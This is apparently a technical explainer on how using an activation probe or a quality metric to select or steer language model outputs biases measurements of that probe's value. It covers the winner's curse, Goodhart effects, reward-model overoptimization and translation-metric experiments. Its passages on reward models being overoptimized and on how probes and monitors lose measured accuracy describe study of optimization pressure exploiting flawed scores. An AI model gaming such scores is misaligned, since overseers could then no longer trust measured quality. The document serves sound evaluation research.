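# How Reusing an Internal Detector to Steer Generation Biases Estimates of Its Value

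## What an internal detector is and what its value could mean

An internal detector, or probe, is a small classifier that takes a language model's activations (the numbers the model computes while producing an answer) and outputs a score for how likely the answer is to be correct. Developers use these scores to flag doubtful answers. They also use them for steering, which means changing what the model outputs. They can use the score to choose one of several answers, guide an edit to the activations, or decide which answers to send back for correction. Steering with a detector changes which answers are available to test it on, so the usual measurements of its quality can be too high or too low.

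### Activations and probes

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes each token through a stack of layers. Each layer produces a vector h, a list of numbers, for every token. These vectors are called activations, or hidden states. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (Kirin, 2026) probed a model with 2,048 numbers in each vector and averaged the vectors over token positions. *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (Xi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) instead read a single vector, at the last token before the answer. Reading activations takes little extra compute, because the model computes them anyway. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) gives this as the main attraction of probes that flag requests for help with cyberattacks. Google has deployed these probes in its Gemini models.

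The simplest probe is linear:

score s = w·h + b

The product w·h is the sum of the numbers in h, each multiplied by its own weight in w, and b is a constant. The function σ(s) = 1/(1 + e^(−s)) turns the score into a probability p, so a score of 0 becomes 0.5 and a score of 2 becomes 0.88.

Training requires answers labelled y = 1 for correct and y = 0 for incorrect. Xi and colleagues took their training answers from 10,000 questions in the quiz dataset TriviaQA, used a second language model to grade them, and audited 700 samples by hand. Logistic regression then finds the w and b that minimise the average of −[y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p)], plus a penalty on large weights. A quicker method subtracts the mean activation of the incorrect answers from the mean activation of the correct ones and uses the difference as w. With either method, w is a direction in the space of activations, so it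 can be used both to read a model and to steer it.

### Ranking, calibration and held-out data

The usual measure of a detector is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the probability that a randomly drawn correct answer scores above a randomly drawn incorrect one, with ties counting half. A value of 0.5 is chance, and 1 is perfect separation.

If a detector carries no information, its measured AUROC varies by chance around 0.5, with a standard deviation of √((n₁ + n₀ + 1) / (12·n₁·n₀)) for n₁ correct and n₀ incorrect answers. *GAPS* (Fereidouni, Sajjad and colleagues, 2026) uses this formula to discard neurons that carry no information. With 40 answers of each kind, the standard deviation is 0.065, so a measured AUROC of 0.60 would be weak evidence that a detector carries information. The formula assumes that answers are independent, but several answers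 to the same question are not, so Kirin computes intervals by resampling whole questions.

Training rewards a probe for using any feature that correlates with the label, including question difficulty, so a high AUROC doesn't identify what the probe has detected. On Kirin's synthetic logic questions, a probe on the first 48 tokens of reasoning reached an AUROC of 0.758. A predictor using only proof depth and prompt length, without any activations, reached 0.686. AUROC pooled over all questions can therefore differ from AUROC computed among answers to the same question.

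AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, while calibration depends on their values. If the scores are calibrated probabilities, about 70% of answers with a probability near 0.7 should be correct. Expected calibration error groups answers into bins by probability and is the average gap between each bin's mean probability and its share of correct answers, weighted by the number of answers in the bin. The Brier score reflects both calibration and ranking. It is the mean of (p − y)², where p is the predicted probability that an answer is correct and y is 1 if it is correct and 0 otherwise.

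A detector can be good at ranking correct answers above incorrect ones but poorly calibrated, or the reverse. Xi and colleagues tested the model Qwen3-14B on EntityQuestions, a set of factual questions, and it answered 26.7% correctly. The confidence the model stated in words had an AUROC of 0.812 but a calibration error of 0.529. Their probe had an AUROC of 0.913 and a calibration error of 0.014. Conversely, a probe that gave every answer a probability of 0.267 would have perfect calibration on this set but an AUROC of 0.5.

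These figures mean little when measured on data used to train or tune the probe, so researchers divide their questions into three parts. They use training data to fit w and b, validation data to make the remaining choices, such as which layer to read and where to set the threshold, and test data, also called held-out questions, only for the final measurement. Xi and colleagues chose the layer and the penalty using only TriviaQA validation data. Kramár and colleagues shared no prompts between the three parts and drew validation and test data from different distributions, so that the threshold would not suit the test set merely because the two sets were alike. All rows from the same question have to go in the same part. In earlier work, Kirin split rows at random, which put near-duplicates of test rows in the training data and inflated the results.

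### Three ways to steer

Best-of-N selection samples N answers to one question, scores each with the probe, and returns the highest-scoring one. The probe affects which answer is returned but does not change the text of any answer.

Activation editing changes the text a model generates. During generation, the developer replaces the current activations h with h + αv, where v is a direction and α sets the strength. The direction may be the probe's own w or a difference of means, as in the truthfulness method from *Inference-Time Intervention* (Li, Patel and colleagues, 2023). A gated version adds α·g(h)·v, where g(h) lies between 0 and 1 and weakens or removes the edit when a detector finds no problem.

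Triggered correction starts a repair when the detector's score crosses a threshold. Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026), in *Features as Rewards*, built such a system at the company Goodfire. Their probe estimates the probability that a claim is false. When the estimate exceeds 0.7, the model has to reconsider the claim and maintain, retract or correct it.

In *Say What You Know*, Wei, Kong and colleagues (2026) use a probe to trigger an edit in a model that handles images and video. They insert a trained vector ahead of the visual input only when the sign of the probe's score disagrees with the model's yes-or-no answer.

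### One probe, four numbers

Suppose a team runs a question-answering model that samples four answers to each question. A probe scores the answers, and the user receives the one with the highest score. The team then wants to report how good the probe is. The table gives invented results for four questions, with scores as probabilities.

| Question | Returned answer | Other three answers |
|---|---|---|
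| A | 0.95 correct | 0.75 correct, 0.65 correct, 0.60 correct |
| B | 0.90 wrong | 0.55 correct, 0.50 correct, 0.35 wrong |
| C | 0.85 correct | 0.40 wrong, 0.20 wrong, 0.10 wrong |
| D | 0.70 correct | 0.30 wrong, 0.15 wrong, 0.05 wrong |

The report could include four numbers. In the formulas, s⁺ is the score of a random correct answer and s⁻ is the score of a random incorrect one.

| Quantity | Formula | Value |
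|---|---|---|
| Score of the chosen output | S = mean of p over returned answers | 0.85 |
| Detection value on untouched outputs | D₀ = P(s⁺ > s⁻) + ½P(s⁺ = s⁻), over all sampled answers | 0.89 |
| Detection value on steered outputs | D₁ = P(s⁺ > s⁻) + ½P(s⁺ = s⁻), over returned answers | 0.33 |
| Steering value | V = P(returned answer correct) − P(alternative answer correct) | 0.75 − 0.50 = +0.25 |

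The alternative in the last row is a random pick among the four answers. "Detection value" without further words means D₀.

All four numbers describe the same probe on the same day. The sixteen scores average 0.50 and half of the sixteen answers are correct, so the scores are calibrated on average. The four returned answers have an average score of 0.85, but only three of them are correct. D₁ is based on only three pairs, and its fall is larger than a realistic sample would usually show.

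A detector's value for detection is a poor guide to its value for steering when steering consists of editing activations. Vankadaru, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Readable but Not Controllable*, detected false medical answers in four models with AUROCs between 0.77 and 0.86. They then tried to reduce these errors by steering, using random neurons and unrelated directions for comparison, but gained no reliable control across 16 combinations of model and dataset. Roy, Misra and colleagues (2026), in *Detection Without Correction*, added a probe-derived direction to seven models at six strengths and corrected none of the wrong answers. An intervention that was too weak would also correct none, and they edited only one layer at one token position. In small tests, Kirin tried seven ways of choosing the direction and found no consistent gain.

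How well steering appears to work can depend on how its effect is measured. Bajwa and Poesio (2026), in *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, steered an 8-billion-parameter model towards treating conversations as high-stakes. When they asked the model for a yes-or-no judgment of a conversation it had not written, the strongest edit moved that judgment by 1.34 times the normal gap between low-stakes and high-stakes cases. The same edit hardly changed the text the model wrote, with a judge's rating rising from 1.67 to 2.38 on a ten-point scale.

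When the alternative is the unsteered model, V is the share of answers that steering corrects minus the share it makes wrong. The Wei and colleagues experiments show that the second share can be large: steering every input alike made about 18% of the originally correct answers wrong. For a model that starts at 70% accuracy, that is a loss of 12.6 points, and steering would have to correct 42% of the originally wrong answers to break even. Their gated method raised accuracy on a test of hateful memes from 65.8% to 75.3%, so a readable signal can sometimes be used to improve answers.

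V is also defined only relative to a stated alternative. Kirin ran a real version of the team's experiment, in which a probe chose one of four sampled answers to each logic question. On the 39 held-out questions that had both correct and incorrect answers, the probe picked a correct one 34 times, compared with an expected 23.0 for random picks. A selector that used only surface features, such as the answer's length and whether it hit the token limit, picked correctly 35 times. The steering value is therefore about +28 percentage points against chance and about −3 against the surface features. Most of these questions had a sampled answer that never reached a readable conclusion, and avoiding it was often enough to get a correct one.

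D₀ and D₁ can differ for reasons unrelated to selection. Prasad and colleagues measured an AUROC of 0.94 for their detector on validation data. In the working system, the detector ran on the activations of a retrained model, and a different probe, instead of the grader, identified the claims to check. At a threshold of 0.7, 85% of the claims the detector flagged were false, and it flagged 56% of the false claims. These figures apply to one threshold, while AUROC covers all thresholds, so comparing them does not measure a decline in performance. Still, nobody could have inferred from the AUROC of 0.94 that the detector would miss 44% of false claims.

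The relation between D₁ and V is the least intuitive, and the clearest example comes from medicine. In *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2025) imagine a hospital that gives radiotherapy to all patients with end-stage cancer. The hospital then adopts a model that predicts survival from tumour growth, and treats only patients with slow-growing tumours, who are predicted to live longer. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the patients who lose the treatment are the ones it helped, and they die sooner. The gap in survival between the two groups widens, which raises the model's AUROC even though its use has harmed patients.

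The reverse also happens. If a correction step repaired every answer with a low score, low scores would no longer indicate errors, and D₁ would fall because the steering worked. Measuring calibration instead does not avoid this problem. For a simple setting with one yes-or-no feature and a uniform earlier policy, van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that a model with good calibration both before and after deployment has not changed outcomes. If the same predictions match the outcomes under both policies, the outcomes must be the same.

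The team with the four sampled answers can go wrong in five ways. It can present the 0.85 as evidence of quality, even though it used that score to select the answers. It can compute AUROC on the returned answers and report it as the probe's accuracy on ordinary ones, ignoring that steering changed the outputs. It can compare against the wrong baseline, such as a random pick when users would otherwise have received the most common of the four answers. It can take its correctness labels from the same grader that labelled the probe's training answers, so that mistakes the probe learned from the grader count as successes. Finally, it can tune the layer, the threshold or the steering strength on the same questions it reports results for.

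## Theory: what selecting by a score does to the score and to its measured accuracy

When a team returns the highest-scoring of several answers, that answer's score usually overstates its quality. In the four-question example, the returned answers had an average score of 0.85, but only three of the four were correct. A simple model predicts how large this overstatement is and how much better the returned answers really are.

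### The winner's curse in best-of-N selection

Suppose a detector gives each answer the score

S = T + E

where T is the answer's true quality, such as the grade an expert would give it, and E is the detector's error. T and E are independent, and both follow normal distributions with a mean of zero. The reliability of the score is the share of its variance that comes from true quality:

h² = Var(T) / Var(S)

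(This h is unrelated to the activation vector h.) A reliability of 1 means the score is perfect, and 0 means it carries no information about quality.

The highest of N scores has an expected value of κ_N·sd(S), where sd is the standard deviation and κ_N is the expected maximum of N independent draws from a standard normal distribution. κ_N is 0 for one draw, about 1.03 for four and about 1.77 for 16.

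An answer with score s has an expected quality of h²·s. A high score usually reflects both good quality and a favourable error, and on average each contributes in proportion to its variance. The choice depends only on the scores, so once the winner's score is known, the fact that it won adds nothing about its quality. This gives three formulas:

- expected score of the winner = κ_N·sd(S)
- expected true quality of the winner = h²·κ_N·sd(S)
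- expected overstatement = (1 − h²)·κ_N·sd(S)

If T and E both have a variance of 1, sd(S) is 1.41 and h² is 0.5. The last column gives the expected quality of the set's best answer, which a perfect detector would choose.

| N | Winner's score | Winner's true quality | Overstatement | Best available quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 1.46 | 0.73 | 0.73 | 1.03 |
| 16 | 2.50 | 1.25 | 1.25 | 1.77 |

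With four samples, the user receives an answer 0.73 standard deviations better than average, which is half the gain indicated by the scores. Taking more samples raises both the answer's true quality and the amount by which its score overstates that quality.

*The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (Hu and Tang, 2026) derives these formulas for language models that rewrite their own instructions and keep the highest-scoring version. The formula for true quality is the breeder's equation, which breeders use to predict how much of the selected parents' advantage their offspring will inherit.

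This happens even when the detector is deterministic. A probe always gives the same activations the same score, so scoring an answer twice reveals no error, but E is the whole difference between score and quality, whatever its cause. *Decision System Engineering* (Arbuzov, 2026) reaches the same overstatement in a model of selection procedures such as hiring and peer review, and notes that it depends on the variance of the whole error, including any bias that a judge repeats each time. Averaging several judges reduces only the errors they don't share. By Arbuzov's formula, averaging twelve judges whose biases have a correlation of 0.9 reduces bias about as much as averaging 1.1 independent judges. Averaging several probes trained on the same labels could help less than expected for the same reason.

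The size of the curse also depends on the comparison used. *Valuing Winners* (2026), a paper on randomised experiments, lists three definitions of it. One subtracts the winner's own true value from its estimate, which gives 0.73 for four answers. Another subtracts the true value of the best option, which gives 1.46 − 1.03 = 0.43. The third compares the winner with a control, as steering value does. Regret is a separate quantity that measures the value the user loses through imperfect selection, here 1.03 − 0.73 = 0.30. It depends only on which answer the detector chose, whatever score it reported.

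With four samples, the detector achieves a gain of 0.73 out of a possible 1.03, or 71%, but its scores overstate the gain by a factor of two. The 71% equals the correlation ρ between score and quality, which in this model is √h². *Proof-Carrying Cognition* (Reddy and Karmakar, 2026) proves that this equality holds for every N, and its simulation results, with 20,000 trials per setting, stayed within 0.011 standard deviations of the formula.

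More samples can make up for an imperfect detector. A detector with ρ = 0.71 must choose among nine answers to match a perfect detector choosing among four. Reddy and Karmakar also offer a shortcut formula, N^(1/ρ²), which gives 16 in this case, but they warn that it is accurate only for very large N.

### When the score carries no information

If h² is 0, the winner's expected score still rises to κ_N·sd(S), but its expected quality stays at the average, so the team would see a large improvement in scores without any improvement for users.

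*Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026) reports an experiment close to this case, but with yes-or-no verdicts instead of normally distributed scores. A model with about one billion parameters produced 32 answers for each problem in a set of school mathematics problems, and a verifier chose one answer for each problem. The experimenters then flipped a random share of the verifier's verdicts.

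| How the answer was chosen | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| No selection | 20.9% |
| Perfect verdicts | 77.2% |
| 10% of verdicts flipped | 53.1% |
| 30% flipped | 28.7% |
| 50% flipped | 21.1% |
| Verifier that checks only the answer's format | 21.3% |
| Most common answer, with no verifier | 45.5% |

With half the verdicts flipped, selection was no better than picking an arbitrary answer. The format checker measured a real property of each answer, but it did no better because format had little to do with correctness.

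Accuracy falls steeply even at a 10% error rate because correct answers can be rare. Suppose one answer in 32 is correct. The verifier accepts the correct answer with probability 0.9, but it also accepts about three of the 31 wrong ones. If the system picks at random among the accepted answers, it is right about 27% of the time. At a 30% error rate, the verifier was still better than no selection but much worse than returning the most common answer. Whether its steering value is positive or negative would therefore depend on which of these is the baseline.

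### The optimizer's curse

The winner's curse does not depend on normal distributions. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) studies it in decision analysis, where an analyst estimates the value of each option and recommends the one with the highest estimate. The paper shows that the chosen option's true value is lower than its estimate on average, even if every estimate is unbiased.

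Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, gives a short proof. Let V be an option's estimated value and μ its true value. Let i be the option with the highest estimate and j the option that is truly best. Then

V_i − μ_i ≥ V_i − μ_j ≥ V_j − μ_j

The first inequality holds because μ_j is at least as large as μ_i, and the second because V_i is at least as large as V_j. Option j is fixed by the true values, so its estimate is unbiased and the right-hand side averages zero. The left-hand side, the overstatement for the chosen option, therefore averages at least zero. The errors can have any distribution and can be correlated with each other.

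The size of the overstatement depends on such details. In Smith and Winkler's simplest example, three options have the same true value and the estimates have a standard deviation of 1. The chosen option's estimate is then too high by 0.85 on average. If the true values are −Δ, 0 and +Δ instead, the best option is easier to find and the overstatement shrinks. At Δ = 1 it is 0.54, according to Smith and Winkler's 2007 correction (the 2006 paper gave 0.22 because of a simulation error). At that separation the highest estimate belongs to the best option 73% of the time, so the chosen option's estimate can be much too high even when the selector is usually right.

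Selecting the option with the highest estimate adds no overstatement on average if all the estimates share the same error. Suppose two options are equally good, and each estimate is equally likely to be one unit too high or one unit too low. If the errors are independent, at least one estimate is too high 75% of the time, so the higher estimate is too high by half a unit on average. If the errors are always the same, the average overstatement is zero.

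Hu and Tang separate the error that all candidates share from the error specific to each. They compute the reliability that governs selection using only the variation among candidates, because a shared error doesn't change their order. For a detector, a shared error might come from the question, as when a probe overrates every answer on a familiar topic by the same amount. Applying the formulas to best-of-N therefore requires the reliability among answers to the same question, which could be much higher or lower than the reliability computed over all questions.

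The curse can also arise with a single candidate, if the team keeps it only when it appears to help. Hu and Tang give the example of a change whose true effect is −e, measured with a normally distributed error of standard deviation e. The measurement is unbiased, but 16% of the time it is positive, and in those cases it overstates the true effect by 1.53e on average. If a team tests one harmful steering method and reports it only when the measured gain is positive, any gain it reports will be false.

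### Regressional Goodhart and the limits of the normal model

AI researchers discuss the same effect under Goodhart's law: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, distinguish four ways this can happen. In regressional Goodhart, the measure equals the goal plus noise, as in the model S = T + E, so choosing high values of the measure also selects for noise. They conclude that only an exact measure avoids this problem.

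Regressional Goodhart makes selection less useful than it looks, but not harmful. In the normal model, expected quality is h² times the score, so it keeps rising with N as long as h² is above 0. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) derived the same relationship for reward models, which developers train to score answers as people would, but its experiments showed that the relationship was incomplete.

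They used one large reward model as a stand-in for true quality and trained smaller reward models on its judgments. They then sampled n answers, with n as high as 60,000, and picked the one that a smaller model scored highest. As n grew, quality according to the large model first rose and then fell. The formula they fitted was

R = d(α − βd), with d = √(ln n − (n − 1)/n)

R is the gain in true quality, d measures how far selection moves the outputs from the model's ordinary answers, and α and β depend on the reward model. The gain peaks at d = α/(2β). Choosing among 16 answers gives d = 1.35, and choosing among 60,000 gives d = 3.16.

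Gao and colleagues attribute most of the decline to extremal Goodhart, in which selection favors unusual answers for which the measure no longer matches the goal. For example, longer answers might always be better in the training data, so the reward model learns to score longer answers higher. Strong selection then picks answers much longer than any in that data, where extra length no longer helps.

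The result of optimising a measure also depends on how common very large errors are, as El-Mhamdi and Hoang prove in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024). If such errors are much more common than under a normal distribution, further optimisation can become useless for the true goal or harmful to it. Their follow-up, *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law. An independence-free and paradigm-agnostic formalisation* (2025), drops the assumption that the error is independent of the goal.

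An ordinary correlation can therefore be a poor guide to how well selecting by a score will work. In Reddy and Karmakar's experiments with computer-generated programs, a learned verifier's scores had a correlation of about 0.50 with true quality, but the verifier achieved only 32% of what a perfect verifier would when choosing among 4,096 programs. When language models judged code from another language model, the correlation was only about 0.12, yet they achieved 74% of what a perfect verifier would when choosing among 32 candidates.

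Best-of-N uses only the order of the scores. Squaring positive scores, for example, can change their average and their correlation with quality, but Best-of-N still picks the same answer. Reddy and Karmakar therefore replaced the ordinary correlation with one based on ranks. With that change, their predictions for the language-model judges had a median error of about 4%, whereas the predictions based on ordinary correlation had been off by 79 percentage points.

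### Why fresh data do not cure a misspecified score

A common remedy for the winner's curse is to choose with one set of data and evaluate with another. Chance errors in the second set are unrelated to the choice, so they don't favour the winner. But a detector can also be consistently wrong because its form is too simple to match the truth, which statisticians call misspecification. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin, 2026) constructs an example in which fresh data reproduce the false result.

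The example has one input, t, spread evenly between 0 and 1. The true outcome rises in a straight line and then falls back to zero:

f(t) = t·y_max/t₀ for t ≤ t₀

f(t) = (1 − t)·y_max/(1 − t₀) for t > t₀

An analyst fits a straight line through the origin, βt, to unlimited data without noise. Least squares gives β = (1 + t₀)·y_max/2. The line rises with t, so the analyst chooses t = 1, where the predicted outcome is (1 + t₀)·y_max/2 and the true outcome is 0.

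With y_max = 1 and t₀ = 0.99, the predicted outcome is 0.995. The model looks excellent by the usual tests, with a mean squared error of 0.0033 and 96% of the variation in outcomes explained. Its errors are large only near the top 1% of inputs, which is where the optimiser selects. Fitting the model to a second data set, however large and independent, gives the same line and so appears to confirm the false prediction.

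Bastani and colleagues let the optimiser pick any t. Best-of-N is milder, because it can pick only from the values that happen to occur in the sample. If t is a feature of an answer and βt is the detector's score, the same curve gives these averages:

| N | Winner's score | Winner's true quality |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 0.80 | 0.79 |
| 16 | 0.94 | 0.87 |
| 64 | 0.98 | 0.73 |
| 256 | 0.99 | 0.36 |

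With four samples, the detector is almost as good as its scores suggest. With 256, the selected sample comes from the top 1% of inputs 92% of the time and is worse on average than a random pick. A team that tested this detector at N = 4 would see little sign of this problem.

A more flexible model doesn't necessarily solve the problem. Developers usually penalise large weights to keep a model stable, as they do with probes, and the penalty can create consistent errors. In another example from Bastani and colleagues, a programme sends people to place A or place B. A person's outcome is b·x in either place, where x is a personal characteristic, so it makes no difference who goes where. But nearly everyone in the data went to B, so it is hard to tell from the data whether x affects outcomes in both places or only in B.

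The penalty splits the effect evenly between these two explanations. The fitted model then correctly predicts b·x in B but wrongly predicts b·x/2 in A, so A looks better for anyone with a negative x. If x has a standard normal distribution, sending those people to A produces a predicted gain of about 0.20b and a true gain of zero. This happens even though the model family contains the true model and the fitted model predicts historical outcomes well, since almost none of those outcomes come from A. The false gain can persist in large data sets if placements in A are rare enough.

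Bastani and colleagues also simulated a programme that assigns refugees to 43 locations, built so that no assignment could raise expected employment. They trained models on 33,000 simulated refugees, used them to assign 1,000 more, and then used the same models to predict how much employment would improve. The predicted gains reached around 60%, comparable to the 22–75% in published studies of real programmes. Re-evaluating the assignments with models trained on resampled data removed most of the false gain for one of the three model types, but large gains remained for the other two. Evaluating the real programmes this way would therefore show a gain whether or not they worked. The practice is common. Of 55 papers in the journal *Management Science* that reported improvements from data-driven decisions, 53 relied on a model to estimate them.

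Researchers cannot observe how a refugee would have fared in a different city, so they rely on predictions. Developers of language models can instead have an independent grader check the answers that their detector selected. On held-out questions, this measures true quality directly, so neither chance errors nor misspecification in the detector biases the result. The refugee example rules out replacing the grader with a second probe trained on fresh data. Statistical corrections that lower the winner's score to allow for selection have a similar weakness, since they generally assume that the original estimates were unbiased.

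### Range restriction makes the detector look worse

Selection raises the average score of the returned answers but lowers the detector's measured accuracy on them. The returned answers were all chosen for their high scores, so their scores vary less. Because of this reduced variation, called range restriction, the same amount of error obscures more of the relationship between score and quality.

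In the example with unit variances, the correlation between score and quality is 0.71 among all answers, 0.57 among winners with N = 4, and 0.48 among winners with N = 16. The correlation falls because scores vary less among winners. With N = 16, their variance is about 0.59, compared with 2 among all answers. The variance in quality that the score can predict, h⁴·Var(S), therefore falls from 0.25 × 2 = 0.5 to 0.25 × 0.59 = 0.15, while the variance it can't predict stays at 0.5. The score explains 0.15/0.65, or 23%, of the variance in quality among winners, compared with 50% among all answers, and the square root of 0.23 gives the correlation of 0.48.

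Selection also lowers a measure closer to AUROC, the probability that the higher-scoring of two answers is the better one. This probability is 0.75 for two randomly chosen answers and about 0.66 for two answers that were each the highest-scoring of 16.

The detector has not changed. An answer with a score of 2 has an expected quality of 1, whether or not it was selected. The whole fall in correlation from 0.71 to 0.48 after deployment comes from testing the detector on a narrower set of answers, but a team that saw the fall might conclude that the detector had stopped working on new data. The team could check by comparing the average quality of returned and unselected answers with the same score. Range restriction alone leaves these averages equal, while a detector that has become worse usually makes them differ.

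The same thing happens when people select. Arbuzov's model reproduces a pattern reported in peer review, in which reviewers agree less about submissions that have already passed a screening. The remaining submissions are closer in quality, so more of the difference between their scores is noise. This problem can also affect a second detector that checks the selected outputs, if its scores are correlated with those of the detector that selected them.

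### Acting on alarms changes the labels

Unlike range restriction, corrections triggered by a detector change the text of the answers, and therefore the labels researchers use to judge the detector.

Suppose a model writes 1,000 claims, of which 200 are false. The detector flags 160 claims, of which 120 are false and 40 are true. Its precision, the share of flagged claims that are false, is 120/160 = 0.75. Its recall, the share of false claims that it flags, is 120/200 = 0.60. A correction step then repairs 90 of the flagged false claims and leaves everything else unchanged.

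An evaluator who sees only the final text finds 110 false claims, 30 of which the detector flagged, and so estimates precision at 30/160 = 0.19 and recall at 30/110 = 0.27. The detector looks nearly useless, although it helped prevent 90 errors and cut the error rate from 20% to 11%. If the correction step had repaired all 120 flagged errors, both estimates would have been zero.

A harmful correction step has the opposite effect. Suppose it corrects no false claims and makes 20 of the 40 flagged true claims false. The table compares the two cases, using the original flags throughout. For a yes-or-no flag, AUROC equals (1 + recall − false alarm rate)/2, where the false alarm rate is the share of true claims that the detector flags.

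| | Original text | After helpful correction | After harmful correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| False claims | 200 | 110 | 220 |
| False claims that were flagged | 120 | 30 | 140 |
| Precision | 0.75 | 0.19 | 0.88 |
| Recall | 0.60 | 0.27 | 0.64 |
| AUROC | 0.78 | 0.56 | 0.81 |

All three measures of accuracy fall when correction helps and rise when it does harm.

Van Amsterdam and colleagues analysed this problem in medicine, and their hypothetical radiotherapy example is a case in which a harmful policy raises the prediction model's AUROC. Their formal results apply under specific conditions. The outcome, the treatment and the feature the model uses all have two possible values. Before deployment, doctors treated either everyone or no one. Afterwards, they treat only patients whose predicted probability of the outcome exceeds a threshold, which means one of the two groups. The mix of patients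 stays the same. If the treatment changes outcomes at all, the direction in which AUROC moves then reveals whether deployment helped:

| What the model predicts | Earlier policy | If AUROC rises | If AUROC falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| A bad outcome | Treat no one | Harmful | Beneficial |
| A bad outcome | Treat everyone | Beneficial | Harmful |
| A good outcome | Treat no one | Beneficial | Harmful |
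| A good outcome | Treat everyone | Harmful | Beneficial |

The alarm example belongs in the top row because the flag predicts a bad outcome (a false claim) and there was no correction before the detector was introduced. The radiotherapy example belongs in the bottom row.

The two rows for good outcomes show why AUROC after deployment can't settle the question alone. Suppose the treatment helps everyone. In both rows, patients with good predictions now receive it and the others do not, which widens the gap in outcomes between the groups and raises AUROC. The data after deployment look the same in both rows, but some patients have gained treatment if no one received it before, and some have lost it if everyone did.

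Under these conditions, whether deployment does harm depends on who gains or loses treatment and how the treatment affects them, not on the model's AUROC before deployment. In simulations, van Amsterdam and colleagues found harmful cases in which AUROC rose by more than 0.1, even though they considered only treatments that were beneficial on average. Harm did not require the treatment to work very differently in the two groups.

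The proofs do not cover a detector with a continuous score, or a system that already corrected some answers before the detector was added, so the table is less useful in those cases. Van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend measuring outcomes directly, by giving randomly chosen caregivers access to the model and comparing their patients' outcomes with those of other caregivers' patients. The comparison is easier for a language model because a team can keep the uncorrected text and grade both versions.

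## Controlled comparisons: when the score that selects outputs also grades them

In theory, a score that selects outputs overstates their quality. Measuring by how much requires other measures of quality for the same outputs, and machine translation has many. Researchers can select translations with any of more than a dozen automatic metrics, grade the selected ones with the same metric or any other, and compare the scores with the errors that bilingual raters mark. These metrics are computed from text, whereas a probe's score is computed from activations, but either can be used to pick the highest-scoring of N outputs.

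### Selecting translations with a metric

Lexical metrics, such as BLEU and chrF, count the words or characters that a translation shares with a human-written reference translation. Neural metrics, such as COMET, BLEURT and MetricX, are models trained to predict human ratings. Many neural metrics also need a reference, but quality-estimation (QE) metrics need only the source text and the translation.

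QE decoding is best-of-N selection with a QE metric in place of the probe.

Minimum Bayes risk (MBR) decoding lets a system select with a metric that needs a reference, even though nobody has written one for the new text. The system samples N translations and uses each of them as a stand-in reference. If u(h, y) is the metric's score for translation h when y is the reference, the system returns the h with the highest value of

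(1/N) Σⱼ u(h, yⱼ)

This is the translation most similar to the samples on average, according to the metric. A mistake tends to lower a sample's score if no other sample shares it, but can raise the score if most of them do. With 128 samples, the system makes 128 × 128 = 16,384 comparisons for each source text.

The usual baseline is greedy decoding, in which the model writes a single translation by taking the most probable token at each step.

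### Crossing selectors with graders

In *Mitigating Metric Bias in Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding*, Kovacs, Deutsch and Freitag (2024) sampled 128 translations of each source text from Google's Gemini 1.0 Pro, across 14 language pairs. They selected translations with each of 17 metrics, some of which they used only for African or Indian languages, then graded the selections with both the metric used to select them and the others. The table shows some of the results. Higher scores are better except on MetricX, which estimates the amount of error.

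| Selected by | MetricX grade | XCOMET-XXL grade | COMET22 grade | chrF grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No selection (greedy) | 1.58 | 82.3 | 85.2 | 57.2 |
| MetricX | 0.656 | 85.5 | 84.9 | 50.3 |
| MetricX-QE | 0.899 | 84.4 | 84.4 | 49.3 |
| XCOMET-XXL | 1.25 | 89.9 | 85.0 | 50.4 |
| COMET22 | 1.40 | 84.7 | 87.4 | 55.3 |
| chrF | 1.54 | 82.6 | 85.7 | 58.6 |

In each column, the translations selected by that column's metric got the best grade. This is true by definition for QE decoding, where the system maximised the grade itself, but not for MBR decoding, where the metric compared translations with other samples to select them and with human references to grade them.

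Selecting with MetricX cut the MetricX error score by 58%. Selecting with MetricX-QE, a related metric that needs no reference, still cut it by 43%. Both selections also scored better than greedy decoding on XCOMET-XXL, which is from another family of neural metrics. But chrF fell by about seven points. The metrics alone aren't enough to resolve this disagreement, because a lexical metric like chrF can penalise a good translation that uses different words from the reference.

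Kovacs and colleagues therefore asked raters to annotate the errors in 400 source segments for each of six language pairs. Scores range from 0 (best) to 25. The same rater annotated all the translations of a given segment, so a harsh rater would affect every system alike.

Selecting outputs by a single metric did not generally beat greedy decoding. It was significantly worse in four combinations of metric and language pair, including MetricX for Chinese to English. On Chinese user reviews, selecting by MetricX reduced the fluency error from 0.51 to 0.22 but raised the accuracy error from 1.23 to 2.36.

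In one example, a buyer asks whether an order has shipped, and the seller's Chinese reply means "not yet, can ship in the afternoon". Selecting with either MetricX or XCOMET-XXL produced a fluent English translation in which the item was out of stock. The rater gave it 10 penalty points for inaccuracy. MetricX gave it an estimated error of 0.26, lower than the 0.66 for the accurate greedy translation, and XCOMET-XXL gave it a perfect score. An evaluator who selected with one of these metrics and graded with the other would have missed the mistake.

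Earlier studies found that people preferred translations selected by a single metric. Kovacs and colleagues suggest that those gains came mainly from better fluency and style, and that newer models are already so fluent that the loss of accuracy now cancels the benefit. Their results come from one translation model, with one rater for each translation.

Selecting with several metrics at once worked better. The ensemble ranked the 128 samples by each metric and returned the one with the best average rank. The most successful version used every metric whose licence allowed commercial use, both neural and lexical. Raters scored it significantly better than greedy decoding overall, and it had the best score in five of the six language pairs. In the shipping example, COMET22 scored the false version below the greedy translation, which lowered its average rank, and the ensemble returned a clumsier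 translation with no accuracy errors. However, ensembles also tended to score better on the metrics they contained, so those metrics were still not safe to use as graders.

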